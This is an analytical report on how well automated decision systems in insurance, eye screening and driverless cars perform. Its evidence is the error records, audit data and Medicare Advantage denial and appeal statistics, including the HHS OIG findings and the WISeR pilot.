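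The share of health insurers using AI depends on which insurers are counted. Stanford HAI reports that 37% say they use it for prior authorization, 44% for claims adjudication (deciding whether to pay a claim and how much) and 56% for utilization management (checking whether care is necessary). These percentages match the counts in the NAIC report only if they include insurers that expected to start within a year. Humphreys gives different figures, which appear to leave out insurers that had no plans to use AI for the task.

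| Task | Insurers with AI in production | Share of all 93 | Share in Humphreys' memo | Share in Stanford HAI's brief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior authorization | 18 | 19% | 29% | 37% |
| Claims adjudication | 31 | 33% | 62% | 44% |
| Utilization management | 42 | 45% | 70% | 56% |

The lowest share for each task is the best estimate of how many insurers were already using AI for it. That estimate is still uncertain for prior authorization because the survey's counts are inconsistent, as noted earlier.

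NAIC asked companies what percentage of their AI algorithms, excluding generalized linear models, ran with no human intervention. Of the 84 that answered, 54 said none, another 27 said 5% or less, one said 20% and two said 75%. These are shares of algorithms rather than decisions, so an algorithm that paid a million claims would count the same as a rarely used one. One company objected to the question for this reason, asking whether it should count decisions by number or by impact.

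### What insurers test, and whom they tell

Of the 84 health insurers that answered the regulators, 69 said they documented the accuracy of their AI's results, 64 said they analyzed its errors and 60 said they documented drift. It is hard to see how the 15 that did not document accuracy could know whether their software deserves trust.

These are the companies' own answers, and readers can't tell from a "yes" how accurate the software was or whether the test was any good. The NAIC report gives no error rates, and individual companies' answers are confidential. The states also agreed not to use the answers to judge whether a company was complying with the law, which may have made companies more candid.

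Far fewer insurers, only 11 of the 48 that answered, said they disclose to doctors and other providers how and when they use AI. About 36% said they tell consumers what data they collect beyond the kind covered by the federal credit-reporting law, and how they use it. So patients and doctors who wanted to base their trust on the software's record would usually have none to look at, and would have to go by their own experience, news reports or their opinion of the insurer.

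One insurer mentioned a more direct way to check whether staff accept AI output too readily, using tools that monitor how long they take over decisions. A reviewer who spends ten seconds on a long medical file probably hasn't read it, whatever she says about her trust in the software. A slow decision is weaker evidence that she has read it, since she may just have left the file open.

### What doctors fear, and why it matters

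Carroll's (2025) presentation for state insurance legislators reports that 61% of physicians are concerned that AI is increasing or will increase denials of prior authorization. Physicians often have to contest these denials, and their views may not match those of patients.

It also measures whether doctors fear more denials, rather than how accurate they think AI is. A doctor could be right to expect more denials whether AI catches requests that human reviewers wrongly approve or refuses care that patients are entitled to. A poll would be more useful if it asked separately about automatic approvals and automatic denials, because someone might welcome an instant approval and still want a person to examine any refusal.

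Trust affects what happens after software makes a mistake, although it can't show that automation is safe. A patient who assumes the computer must be right has less reason to appeal. In Medicare Advantage, the private health plans paid by the US government, patients or their doctors appealed only 11.7% of prior authorization denials, and 81.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part, according to KFF figures cited by Carroll. Out of 1,000 denials, that is about 117 appeals and 96 full or partial reversals.

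The other 883 denials stood. Few of them would have been reversed on appeal if people appealed only when they had a strong case, but about 720 would have been if people appealed regardless of the strength of their case. We can't tell from the appeal figures which is closer to the truth. Misplaced trust in software is only one possible reason people didn't appeal. Stanford HAI mentions another, that patients struggle to understand denial letters. An insurer could find out more by auditing a random sample of denials and comparing the appeal rates for wrong and correct ones.

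Too little trust also causes problems, since patients may contest correct decisions. If patients could easily have a person reconsider a refusal, they might be more willing to accept automated decisions, much as forecasters were more willing to use a model when they had a little control over it. But if patients are like those forecasters, an appeal process may reassure them even when it rarely changes anything. The insurer would have to check how many wrongful denials the process corrects.

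## Systems that already decide without review, and their measured records

The records of systems already in use are better evidence of how well they work than people's trust in them, which is a weak guide. Four kinds of system have run long enough to have such records: those that issue life insurance without a medical exam, those that pay small property claims, those that screen people with diabetes for eye disease, and those that drive cars with nobody at the wheel. Each record measures some errors well but omits others.

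### Life insurance without a medical exam

In traditional life insurance underwriting, applicants have a medical exam and give samples for laboratory tests. An underwriter at the insurance company then judges the risk and either puts the applicant in a risk class, which sets the premium, or refuses the application. Accelerated underwriting skips the exam and samples for applicants who look healthy on other evidence, such as their answers on the form and their prescription history. The first US programs date from 2012, but most began in 2017 or 2018, according to *Accelerated Underwriting* (Seeman and Herzog, 2024). Seeman and Herzog work for Munich Re, a reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers), and wrote the article for the Society of Actuaries.

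A life insurer can waive the medical exam and still have an underwriter review the application. The *Individual Life Next Gen Underwriting Survey* (2025) by Gen Re, another reinsurer, covered 30 US life insurers. About 12% of applications were eligible for a fully automated decision, 47% for an accelerated process that still included an underwriter, and 41% went through traditional underwriting. So most accelerated decisions are not automated in the sense used here.

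Insurers limit eligibility for accelerated underwriting by the applicant's age, the type of policy and the sum insured. If the software can't settle an eligible application, it refers the case to an underwriter, who can ask for the usual tests. The main benefit is speed. Gen Re reports a median time to a decision of seven days for accelerated underwriting and 22 for traditional underwriting. Customers also gave up less often, with 86% of approved applications becoming policies on the automated path, compared with 63% after full underwriting. Part of that gap may be because healthier people, who get better offers, are more likely to qualify for the automated path.

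### Mortality slippage

If the software misses a serious illness, the insurer charges too little for the policy or sells one it would have refused. Mortality slippage is the extra mortality an insurer should expect, because of such mistakes, among customers it accepts through accelerated underwriting. A slippage of 10% means that expected mortality is 10% higher than if full underwriting had selected and classified the customers. The same people would have died under full underwriting, but the insurer would have charged them more or not insured them.

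Hu, Pickett and Waas (2025), in *Assessing Mortality Impact of Digital Underwriting Evidence*, describe the usual calculation. Each risk class has a relative risk, which is its expected mortality compared with a reference group. The insurer adds up the relative risks of its accelerated customers twice, using the classes from full underwriting and then the classes they actually received:

slippage = (total risk under full underwriting ÷ total risk under accelerated underwriting) − 1

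Suppose the software puts 100 applicants in a class with a relative risk of 1, so their relative risks total 100. Full underwriting would keep 81 of them in that class, move four to a better class at 0.8 and 12 to a worse class at 1.5, and refuse the other three, whose relative risk is 3. The total under full underwriting is 111.2, so slippage is 11.2%. The three people who should have been refused add as much to the slippage as the 12 who should have paid more.

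The formula measures errors by their effect on the insurer. The four people placed in too expensive a class pay more than they should, but they reduce slippage by 0.8 points. An insurer could therefore improve its slippage figure by overcharging more of its healthy customers.

### Holdouts and later record checks

To learn what full underwriting would have decided, insurers give some randomly chosen applicants the full tests anyway, a method called random holdouts. They also audit policies after issuing them, usually by asking for the customer's medical records. Seeman and Herzog analyzed both kinds of check on more than 33,000 people in 30 programs over 11 years. The accelerated decision matched the result of the check in 81% of cases. Munich Re's *Misclassification reasons driving mortality slippage in accelerated underwriting*, a follow-up on the same data, reports the agreement rate for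 each method.

| | Random holdouts | Audits after issue |
|---|---|---|
| When the check happens | Before the final decision | After the decision or offer |
| Main evidence | Medical exam and laboratory tests | Doctor's records |
| Same risk class as the accelerated decision | 77% | 86% |
| Estimated mortality slippage | 12% | 15% |

The audits found fewer disagreements than the holdouts but higher slippage, so a simple error rate would have ranked the two results in the wrong order. The holdouts found many small differences and were nine times as likely to find that a customer deserved a better class. The audits found more of the serious mistakes, such as accepting customers the insurer should have refused.

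The tests and the records also reveal different things. Laboratories test for cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine, while a doctor may not know that a patient smokes. Of more than 1,400 confirmed tobacco users in the data, 40% had not told the insurer, and holdouts detected this 1.5 times as often as audits did. Medical records are better at revealing undisclosed illnesses and drug or alcohol problems, which often lead to a refusal. The most common reason for a wrong class was the applicant's build (height and weight), but it usually made only a small difference to the risk.

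Holdouts can miss errors because they require the applicant's cooperation. A smoker who claimed not to smoke can withdraw when the insurer asks for a sample, and the insurer never records the error. Seeman and Herzog cite an earlier Munich Re survey in which the average withdrawal rate was 10%. If those who withdraw are less healthy than those who stay, holdouts underestimate slippage. The possibility of a test may also make applicants more honest, which would reduce errors.

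Full underwriting only approximates an applicant's true risk. Hu and colleagues, who work for the reinsurer RGA, call it an acceptable approximation because insurers have decades of data on deaths in each of its classes. But electronic records can reveal an illness that an exam and blood test miss, so software with access to those records may be right to refuse an applicant whom full underwriting would accept. Because the usual formula for slippage doesn't include credit for such refusals, Hu and colleagues calculated a range, with credit for them at one end and none at the other.

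Too few people insured through accelerated underwriting have died for insurers to measure extra deaths directly. These customers tend to be young and healthy, and a proper mortality study must follow tens of thousands of people for years. In July 2026, *Measuring Mortality Slippage in Accelerated Underwriting* (Hu and Kocisak, 2026) described credible claims data as still emerging. The industry has used accelerated underwriting for more than a decade, but its figures for extra deaths are still estimates based on misclassification.

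### Whether the errors are affordable

A disagreement rate of nearly one in five would exceed most of the error limits discussed earlier. Insurers tolerate it because most of the errors cost them little. Hu and Kocisak give the example of a 35-year-old man who buys $250,000 of cover for 20 years. Accelerated underwriting puts him in the best class for non-tobacco users, although full underwriting would have put him in the standard one. This mistake adds $69 to the present value of the death benefits the insurer expects to pay.

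Under the earlier cost formula, if a fifth of applicants were misclassified by that amount, the average loss would be about $14 per application, so waiving the tests would save money if they cost more than $14. But if one applicant in 100 should have been refused, and each of these added $5,000 to the benefits the insurer expects to pay, the average loss would rise by another $50. The decision to waive the tests therefore depends mostly on how often the software accepts people it should have refused.

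Hu and Kocisak argue that an insurer should choose how to measure slippage according to what it wants from the program. If skipping the exam brings in more customers, slippage works like the cost of a sales promotion, and a percentage is easy to compare with the growth in premiums. If the insurer would have sold the same policies anyway, it saves only the cost of the tests and should compare that saving with the loss in dollars. A modest percentage can still mean a large dollar loss if the errors are concentrated among older customers with large policies.

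Seeman and Herzog found higher slippage among older applicants but lower slippage on larger policies. They suggest that insurers may demand more data and use underwriters more often when the sum is large, though the customers may also differ. This is weak evidence that human review helps. Their estimates combine automated decisions with accelerated decisions made by an underwriter, so they don't show how much slippage comes from missing tests and how much from having no person involved. An insurer could measure this by having underwriters review a random sample of automated files with the same evidence the software had, then sending those applicants for tests.

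Better information may improve decisions more than adding a reviewer does. In a test on more than 800 files, Munich Re added electronic health records to the evidence for accelerated underwriting. The share of applications that could be decided without traditional tests rose from 68% to 79%. With the records, the underwriters in the study also refused or referred some applicants who would otherwise have received an offer. Munich Re sells advice and tools for these programs, so an independent test would be useful. Still, the finding fits the theory that reviewers help most when they have information the software lacks, an advantage that shrinks if the software can obtain the same records.

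### Slippage that rises with use

Slippage has increased over the 11 years of Munich Re's data. New programs joining the study explain part of the rise, but among programs with several years of data, more got worse than improved. Seeman and Herzog think insurers' improvements may have been offset by applicants who learn that they can avoid a blood test and then conceal more. If so, offering the exam-free route changes how applicants behave, and a test on applicants who didn't know about it would be a poor guide to those who choose it because they have something to hide.

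Seeman and Herzog recommend checking a high share of cases at the start, sometimes all of them in a pilot, and fewer once the results look acceptable. Given the upward trend, checks can't safely fall to zero. In the Gen Re survey, 59% of insurers used random holdouts, and 14% did no such checks before or after issue. Among insurers that could estimate the share of cases they held out, the average was about 9%. Of the 26 insurers that estimated their slippage, about two-thirds put it between 6% and 15%, in line with Munich Re's figures.

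Slippage costs insurers money in extra death claims, so they have a strong reason to measure it. They can also pass that cost on to customers. In the Gen Re survey, 79% of the insurers that answered included slippage in their prices, so honest customers help pay for the mistakes. Munich Re notes that if an audit finds that a customer gave false information that mattered, the insurer may rescind (cancel) the policy that the software granted.

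### Small claims paid in seconds

The US company Lemonade sells renters, home, pet and car insurance through an app. Customers report claims to a chatbot called AI Jim, which took 96% of first reports without an employee at the end of 2025, according to Lemonade's *Form 10-K*, its annual report to the US securities regulator. Software handled roughly 55% of claims from start to finish. If the software isn't authorized to settle a claim or something looks wrong, it assigns the claim to an employee based on specialty, qualifications and workload.

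The bot pays some claims in as little as two seconds. Claims for simple thefts and ordinary vet bills are the fastest, while claims for building damage or for injuries the customer allegedly caused may take longer. According to the filing, in many cases a person also reviews the incident before the company approves the claim. The 55% may include some of these cases, and if it does, the share of claims decided without human review is lower.

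The 55% figure also combines payments and refusals. The filing says the bot often "paid or declined" claims within seconds, but doesn't give separate figures for each. Out of 1,000 claims, 550 automated decisions could be 550 payments, or 400 payments and 150 refusals. The two cases would need very different safeguards, because customers lose money when their claims are wrongly refused.

Some refusals need little judgment. If a policy expired in May, a fixed rule can refuse a claim for a theft in June, and the customer can point out the error if the recorded date is wrong. Refusing a claim because it resembles past frauds is harder to justify without review, since an honest customer can't easily show that the resemblance is a coincidence.

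Lemonade's cost of handling a pet claim fell from $44 in 2021 to $14 in 2025, according to its *Shareholder Letter Q4 2025*. If automation accounted for the whole $30 reduction and the average claim were $300, automating payments would save Lemonade money as long as it added fewer than ten wrongful payments per 100 claims.

Lemonade's loss ratio, the share of premiums that goes to claims, also improved, from 73% in 2024 to 64% in 2025. The company credits better pricing and customer selection. But the loss ratio doesn't measure accuracy, because wrongful denials lower it just as catching fraud does. Only separate random audits of paid and refused claims could show how often the bot is wrong.

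Lemonade says it tries to weaken its own incentive to deny legitimate claims by aiming to give money each year to charitable causes that its customers choose. The board can decide to give nothing in any year, and the donations have been small. They total a little over $12 million since 2017, about 1% of the premiums that Lemonade earned in 2025 alone. The company has also been keeping more of its own risk. Reinsurers covered about 55% of its business until June 2025 and about 20% in the following year, so Lemonade now bears more of the cost of each overpayment. This gives it more reason both to catch fraud and to refuse doubtful claims.

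### Screening for diabetic eye disease

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorized IDx-DR, the first system it had allowed to give a screening result without a clinician also interpreting the image. The software checks for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in adults with diabetes not previously diagnosed with it. Staff at an ordinary doctor's office photograph the back of each eye, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another screening in 12 months. If the photographs aren't good enough, it gives no result, and the patient needs new photographs or a visit to a specialist.

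Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) reported the trial that supported the authorization in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. They enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites and compared the software's results with those of a specialist center that graded more detailed images. The software detected 87.2% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. It gave a result for 96.1% of patients. Abràmoff founded the company that made the software, and the company paid for the trial, but the outside center supplied the reference diagnoses.

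Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have the disease. At the trial's rates, the software would refer 87 of those 100 to a specialist and miss 13. It would also refer about 84 healthy patients. The specialist would see about 171 people instead of 1,000, and roughly half would have the disease.

The specialist corrects the 84 false alarms within one visit. The 13 missed cases go uncorrected because patients told to come back in a year have no reason to see a specialist sooner. The next screening may catch the disease, since retinopathy usually develops slowly, but only if the patient returns. A clinic that looked only at what its specialists found would never learn about the missed cases. To estimate how many there were, it would have to send a random sample of cleared patients for a full examination.

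Conditions in a working clinic can also differ from those in a trial. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes how nurses in Thailand used a different system, made by Google. In the first six months, the software rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to grade, partly because the nurses often worked in badly lit rooms. Rejecting an image is safer than guessing, but it may send a healthy patient on a long trip to a specialist. A system can therefore make few errors in the field and still be much less useful than its trial suggested.

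### Driverless cars

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Its software decides when to brake or turn, and no one could review those decisions in time. The company limits the risk by choosing where the cars operate and mapping those areas in advance. In a confusing situation, a car can get guidance from remote staff or stop. Stopping is usually safer than continuing, though a stopped car can block traffic or an ambulance.

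In *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues (2024) measured the results by counting liability insurance claims, in which someone demands payment for injury or damage that the car allegedly caused. They compared these with data from the reinsurer Swiss Re on more than 500,000 claims across 200 billion miles of human driving.

| Claims over 25.3 million miles | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Difference |
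|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | 88% fewer |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 26 | 92% fewer |

Insurance claims include many small collisions that police reports miss, and they count money that a company may have to pay. But two injury claims is a small number. Allowing only for chance, the true rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 99% below the human rate. Even a 70% reduction would be a large improvement.

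The comparison group is harder to assess. Swiss Re's data describe privately owned cars, matched to Waymo's by area. A private car insured in Phoenix may spend much of its time on highways or in other towns, while a taxi drives mostly in the city center. The private cars also include old vehicles without modern safety features. Di Lillo and colleagues therefore also compared Waymo with recent models, and Waymo still had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims. The human drivers still vary in sobriety and experience. A sober and experienced driver should expect fewer claims than the average, so the result is weaker evidence about whether she would be safer in a Waymo.

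The researchers worked for Waymo and Swiss Re, and Waymo benefits from a favorable result. Waymo staff also wrote a later paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). It counted crashes instead of insurance claims and reported 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse than the human benchmark. Outsiders can check part of this result because US rules require companies to report crashes of automated vehicles to the government. The mileage and the choice of benchmark are more open to dispute.

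Neither distance is long enough to measure a death rate. American drivers average a little over one death per 100 million miles. By the rule for clean audits given earlier, a company would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that its rate was below one per 100 million.

Some insurers already charge a separate rate for driving done by software. Lemonade charges half its usual rate per mile when a Tesla drives itself using a system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), and expects to cut the price further if the safety data improve. The discount is limited evidence of how safely the software drives on its own, because the system requires a human driver to supervise it. An insurer may also set a low price to win customers, and Lemonade lists the possible failure of this pricing model among its risks.

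### Where the safeguards are missing

The four deployments differ in how narrow the task is, how soon anyone learns of an error, what happens when the software can't decide, and who pays when it is wrong.

| System | Task | How errors come to light | If the software can't decide | Who bears the cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life underwriting | Limited by age, policy type and sum | Holdouts and audits; deaths take years | An underwriter decides, with tests if needed | Insurer for undercharging; customer for overcharging |
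| Small claims | Mostly simple losses | Customers contest refusals; overpayments need audits | An employee decides | Insurer for overpayment; customer for wrongful denial |
| Eye screening | One disease, one kind of photograph | Specialists check positive results only | New photographs or a specialist | Patient, and possibly the clinic or maker |
| Driverless taxis | Any traffic within a mapped area | Crashes are visible at once | The car stops or asks for guidance | Company and its insurers pay claims; injured people suffer the harm |

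Narrowing a task makes a system easier to test before use but does little to reveal its mistakes afterward. Driving is the least narrow of these tasks, yet it has some of the best feedback, because a crash leaves a damaged car and usually someone with a reason to complain. Eye screening, the narrowest, gives almost no feedback on the errors that matter most.

The fallback is safest in life insurance, where referring an application usually just delays it by a few weeks, although an applicant can die uninsured in the meantime. In eye screening, the fallback works only if the patient can reach a specialist, and in driving there may be no safe option left by the time the software detects a problem.

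Insurers lose money when their software undercharges sick people or pays false claims, but not directly when it overcharges healthy applicants or refuses valid claims. Their checks focus on the errors that lose them money. Life insurers, for example, have a detailed system for finding customers who pay too little. They could use the same holdouts to find out how many pay too much, but their standard measure counts those customers as a gain.

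These records also come from organizations that chose to measure their systems and publish results. Seeman and Herzog could analyze only programs whose insurers ran checks and shared the results, and they left out those with fewer than 50 cases. Their figures therefore exclude insurers that run no holdouts, whose slippage may well be higher. Driverless car records have the same limitation. General Motors stopped funding Cruise, a competitor of Waymo, in December 2024, a year after one of Cruise's cars had dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Waymo's claims record covers only its own cars in the cities it has chosen, and a company with a worse record would have had less reason to commission such a study.

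## What audits show about health insurance denials

Government auditors can get records that companies would not have published voluntarily. In June 2026, the Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) released two reports on how Medicare Advantage insurers handle requests for care after a hospital stay. It collected data from the program's 19 largest insurers on prior authorization requests that they or their contractors had processed in June 2024. These insurers covered 29.3 million people, or 86% of Medicare Advantage enrollees.

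### Requests for skilled nursing

Skilled nursing facilities provide short-term nursing and therapy to people recovering from illness, injury or surgery. The 19 insurers denied 12% of requests for admission to these facilities, according to HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026). Patients and their providers appealed 18% of those denials and won 95% of the appeals. MedPage Today's *Private Medicare Denies Long-Term and Rehab Care at Exceedingly High Rates* (2026) reports the underlying counts as about 109,400 requests, 13,500 denials, 2,445 appeals and 2,313 reversals.

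UnitedHealth Group, which owns the insurer UnitedHealthcare, received 42% of the appeals and reversed the denial in 99.7% of them, upholding about three of roughly 1,000. The other 18 insurers together reversed about 91%, so the overall rate would be high even without UnitedHealth.

Patients who won their appeals still had to wait for care, often in a hospital bed. An initial denial delayed care after a hospital stay by five to six days on average, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026). For 2,313 patients, that adds up to between 12,000 and 14,000 days of delay in a single month. Many of them would also have owed a daily share of the hospital's charges.

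### What an overturn rate can prove

Let a be the share of denials that people appeal, o the share of those appeals that succeed, and u the share of unappealed denials that were wrong. If every reversal corrects an error and every denial that survives an appeal was right, then

share of denials that were wrong = a × o + (1 − a) × u

Patients appealed 18% of skilled nursing denials, and 95% of those appeals succeeded, so about 17% of all denials were overturned. Nobody has measured how many of the unappealed denials were wrong. The share of all denials that were wrong could therefore be anywhere from 17%, if none of the unappealed denials was wrong, to 99%, if all of them were. It is 95% only if the people who appealed were typical of everyone the insurers refused.

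The appealed denials probably weren't typical. As with Medicare Advantage denials in general, people may appeal mainly when their case is strong, which would put u below 95%. Hospital staff who send many requests may also learn which denials an insurer will reverse. But some patients with strong cases are too ill to appeal or have no relative to help them.

The companion report, HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, covers two more expensive kinds of care. Inpatient rehabilitation facilities provide intensive therapy, for example after a stroke. Long-term care hospitals treat people with several serious conditions, who stay more than 25 days on average. The table's first three columns of figures come from KFF's summary of both reports, and the last two follow from them under the formula's assumptions.

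| Care requested | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Possible share of denials that were wrong | Denials later reversed, as a share of all requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% to 99% | 2% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% to 82% | 7% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% to 77% | 8% |

Skilled nursing had by far the highest overturn rate, but people who requested a long-term hospital stay were about four times as likely as those who requested skilled nursing to receive a denial that the insurer later reversed. This is because insurers denied a much larger share of the requests for long-term hospitals, and patients appealed a larger share of those denials. The overturn rate alone is therefore a poor guide to which requests are most likely to be wrongly denied.

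The overturn rate also depends on who hears the appeal. In Medicare Advantage, the insurer reconsiders its own denial first, so a low overturn rate can mean either that the denials were right or that the insurer's appeal staff tend to repeat the original decision. CVS Health denied 80% of requests for long-term hospitals and reversed only 10% of the denials that people appealed, while Elevance Health reversed 69%. The University of Pittsburgh Medical Center's health system denied only 8% of such requests. All these plans must cover what traditional Medicare covers, so unless their patients differed greatly, some of them were misapplying the rules, though the figures don't show which ones.

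### Reversals that do not mark an error

The minimum of 17% is based on the assumption that every reversal corrected a mistake, but an insurer can also reverse a denial for other reasons, such as new evidence. Suppose a hospital requests a skilled nursing stay for a patient after a hip operation but leaves out the physiotherapist's notes, which show that the patient can't climb stairs. The reviewer refuses the request. The hospital appeals with the notes attached, and the insurer approves the stay. The refusal was reasonable given what was in the file, even though the patient was entitled to the care all along.

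Incomplete files appear to be a problem. LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit providers of care for older people, wants Medicare to standardize requests, partly so that more of them include all the necessary documents from the start. If new documents led to half of the reversals, the insurers would have misjudged at least 9% of the denied requests on the evidence they had, instead of 17%, though the patients would have waited just as long. An insurer could prevent many of these denials by using software to request the missing notes before anyone denies coverage.

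KFF points out another possible reason. If an insurer upholds its denial, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there would hurt the plan's star rating, the quality score that Medicare publishes. An insurer that expects few people to appeal may prefer to reverse its denials for those who do. This could explain why a company reversed all but three of 1,000 denials. It would be a weak defense, though, because the outcome would then depend on whether a patient objected and hardly at all on whether she needed the care.

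HHS OIG said the reversals indicate that some patients were initially refused necessary care, but it could not determine how many of the denials were appropriate, according to TechTarget's *Top Medicare Advantage plans deny up to 80% of rehab requests*.

### Whether software made the errors

Half of the skilled nursing requests went to naviHealth, a UnitedHealth-owned contractor that other insurers also use. It denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that processed requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed. At an 11% denial rate, naviHealth would have issued about 1,600 fewer denials that month, although its patients may have differed from other patients.

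LeadingAge blames naviHealth's algorithm, which is the subject of a lawsuit by patients. HHS OIG's summary of its findings does not mention AI. It compares naviHealth with other organizations, and a contractor's denial rate depends on its software, its staff's judgment and the coverage policy that both follow. The figures therefore don't show whether denials resulted from machine error, human error or a restrictive policy. HHS OIG suggests that contractors may lack training and oversight, or may interpret Medicare's rules differently from the insurers that hired them. If naviHealth interprets the rules differently, its denials could be consistent with its own reading and still be overturned on appeal.

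Policy clearly matters when nursing home residents request skilled nursing. Insurers and their contractors denied it to 40% of the residents who requested it, compared with 11% of everyone else who did. According to LeadingAge, some insurers said that these residents could return to their nursing home and receive occasional nursing or therapy there, and others said that some residents were too impaired to benefit from daily therapy. LeadingAge suspects that the real reason was cost, since the insurer pays for the whole skilled nursing stay. If an insurer's rules require reviewers to refuse such requests, software that applies the rules perfectly can still deny care that Medicare covers.

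### The Senate's investigation

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, drew on more than 280,000 pages of documents, including internal emails and strategy papers, from the three largest insurers: UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for skilled nursing more than doubled in the two years after its parent company bought naviHealth. Axios (2024) reported that UnitedHealthcare's denial rates had risen each year as it introduced automated processes, and that CVS had allegedly used AI to spend less on skilled nursing.

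The timing is some evidence that the software caused the increase, but not proof. A company that wants to spend less might tighten its criteria and buy software in the same year. The pandemic also disrupted hospital care during this period.

The documents are stronger evidence about human review. All three insurers said that a person made every final denial, but the subcommittee described ways employees may have been under pressure to follow the machine's recommendations. If they signed whatever the machine recommended, the denials were effectively automated.

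In July 2026, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to UnitedHealthcare that little seemed to have changed (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2026). They compared the company's denial rate for skilled nursing in 2022, 12.6%, with the rate in June 2024, 12.9%, and wrote that the increase would mean thousands of additional denials a year. That estimate seems too high, because UnitedHealth received 41,486 requests that June, and 0.3% of those is about 125 denials a month, or 1,500 a year. One month may also differ from a yearly average by that much for other reasons, so the figures show a rate that stayed about the same.

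The senators also asked whether company policy still forbids AI from making final denials, and how many patients win an appeal but are then denied similar care. The second question matters because overturn rates count these patients as successes.

### Replies from the insurers and Medicare

The Better Medicare Alliance, which represents Medicare Advantage plans, replied that the data are from 2024. It said insurers have since dropped about 6.5 million prior authorizations across all their markets, including more than 15% of those in Medicare Advantage, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OIG*. Fewer requirements mean fewer denials and less waiting, but the alliance didn't address whether insurers now decide the remaining requests more accurately.

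AHIP, the health insurers' trade association, said the reports don't account for wide variations in the cost and quality of care after a hospital stay. It cited an earlier HHS OIG study that estimated traditional Medicare paid rehabilitation facilities $5.7 billion in 2013 for care that was not reasonable and necessary, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Report finds high denial rates at UnitedHealth, two other Medicare Advantage plans*. Traditional Medicare has rarely required prior authorization, so the estimate is evidence that paying without an advance check leads to many wrongful approvals. That supports having some kind of check, but it doesn't show that the insurers' denials were right, and it is a weak defense of skilled nursing denials that insurers themselves reversed 95% of the time.

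HHS OIG recommended that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, find out why denial rates vary so much and fix the problems in initial reviews. CMS neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendations.

### WISeR, a pilot in traditional Medicare

While the investigators were studying private plans, CMS introduced a similar check in traditional Medicare. Its six-year pilot, WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), began on January 1, 2026, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Doctors there now need prior authorization for 41 services that CMS considers vulnerable to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain. Six technology companies review the requests, and CMS encourages them to use AI.

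The pilot has rules to limit wrongful denials. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, Newsweek) reports that a clinician must review every denial and that the company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. But the company's pay depends on requests that did not lead to a paid claim, so it can still earn money from a wrongful denial that nobody contests. Suppose a company wrongly denies 100 requests and 18 of the patients appeal, the same share as for skilled nursing. Even if all 18 win, the company keeps its payment for the other 82, provided that none of those 82 patients gets the treatment approved later.

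One of the companies, Cohere Health in Texas, says it uses its technology only to automate approvals and never to deny care. Officials estimated that 62% of requests in Texas were approved on the first attempt, according to *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, published by HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. These two statements are compatible, since people could refuse the requests that the software refers to them, or ask for more documents. The remaining 38% therefore doesn't measure how many requests AI denied, or how many were denied overall.

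In the program's first months, between January and March, CMS wrote to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork or patterns of denials that it questioned. The letters became public because the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, had sued for the program's records. Lena Cohen (2026) wrote for EFF, in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, that an earlier batch of about 1,000 pages showed widespread delays and denials, and reports of harm to patients. EFF opposes the program's methods, and complaints can't show how common a problem is. The letters are stronger evidence because CMS hired these companies and had little reason to exaggerate their failures.

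TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that critics also doubt the clinicians are an adequate safeguard, because busy reviewers may accept whatever the software recommends. The experiments on automation bias make this plausible, but nobody has published how often WISeR's clinicians catch errors.

The best evidence of the program's effect so far is a study by Neprash and Barnett in the Journal of the American Medical Association. They compared the change in the six states with the change in the rest of the country to separate the pilot's effect from nationwide trends. In the first six months, epidural steroid injections fell by 15.0% and the other services in the program by 19.5%, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). Services that did not need authorization did not change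 significantly.

Neprash said they can't yet tell whether the care patients did not receive was wasteful or necessary. Some of the drop may reflect patients still waiting for an answer. Some doctors may also have stopped requesting authorization, as doctors in Ohio considered doing for a treatment that needed it for more than one step. An overturn rate would leave out those doctors' patients, because without a request there is no denial to appeal.

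### Data that would settle the question

CMS started a pilot this year to collect more detailed figures from Medicare Advantage plans for each type of service, and expects to require them from 2027. KFF says the data won't be available for several years. Totals by service would show what insurers deny most, but not why. HHS OIG therefore wants CMS to collect a record of every request, including the type of service and the contractor. Those two details wouldn't show whether software was involved.

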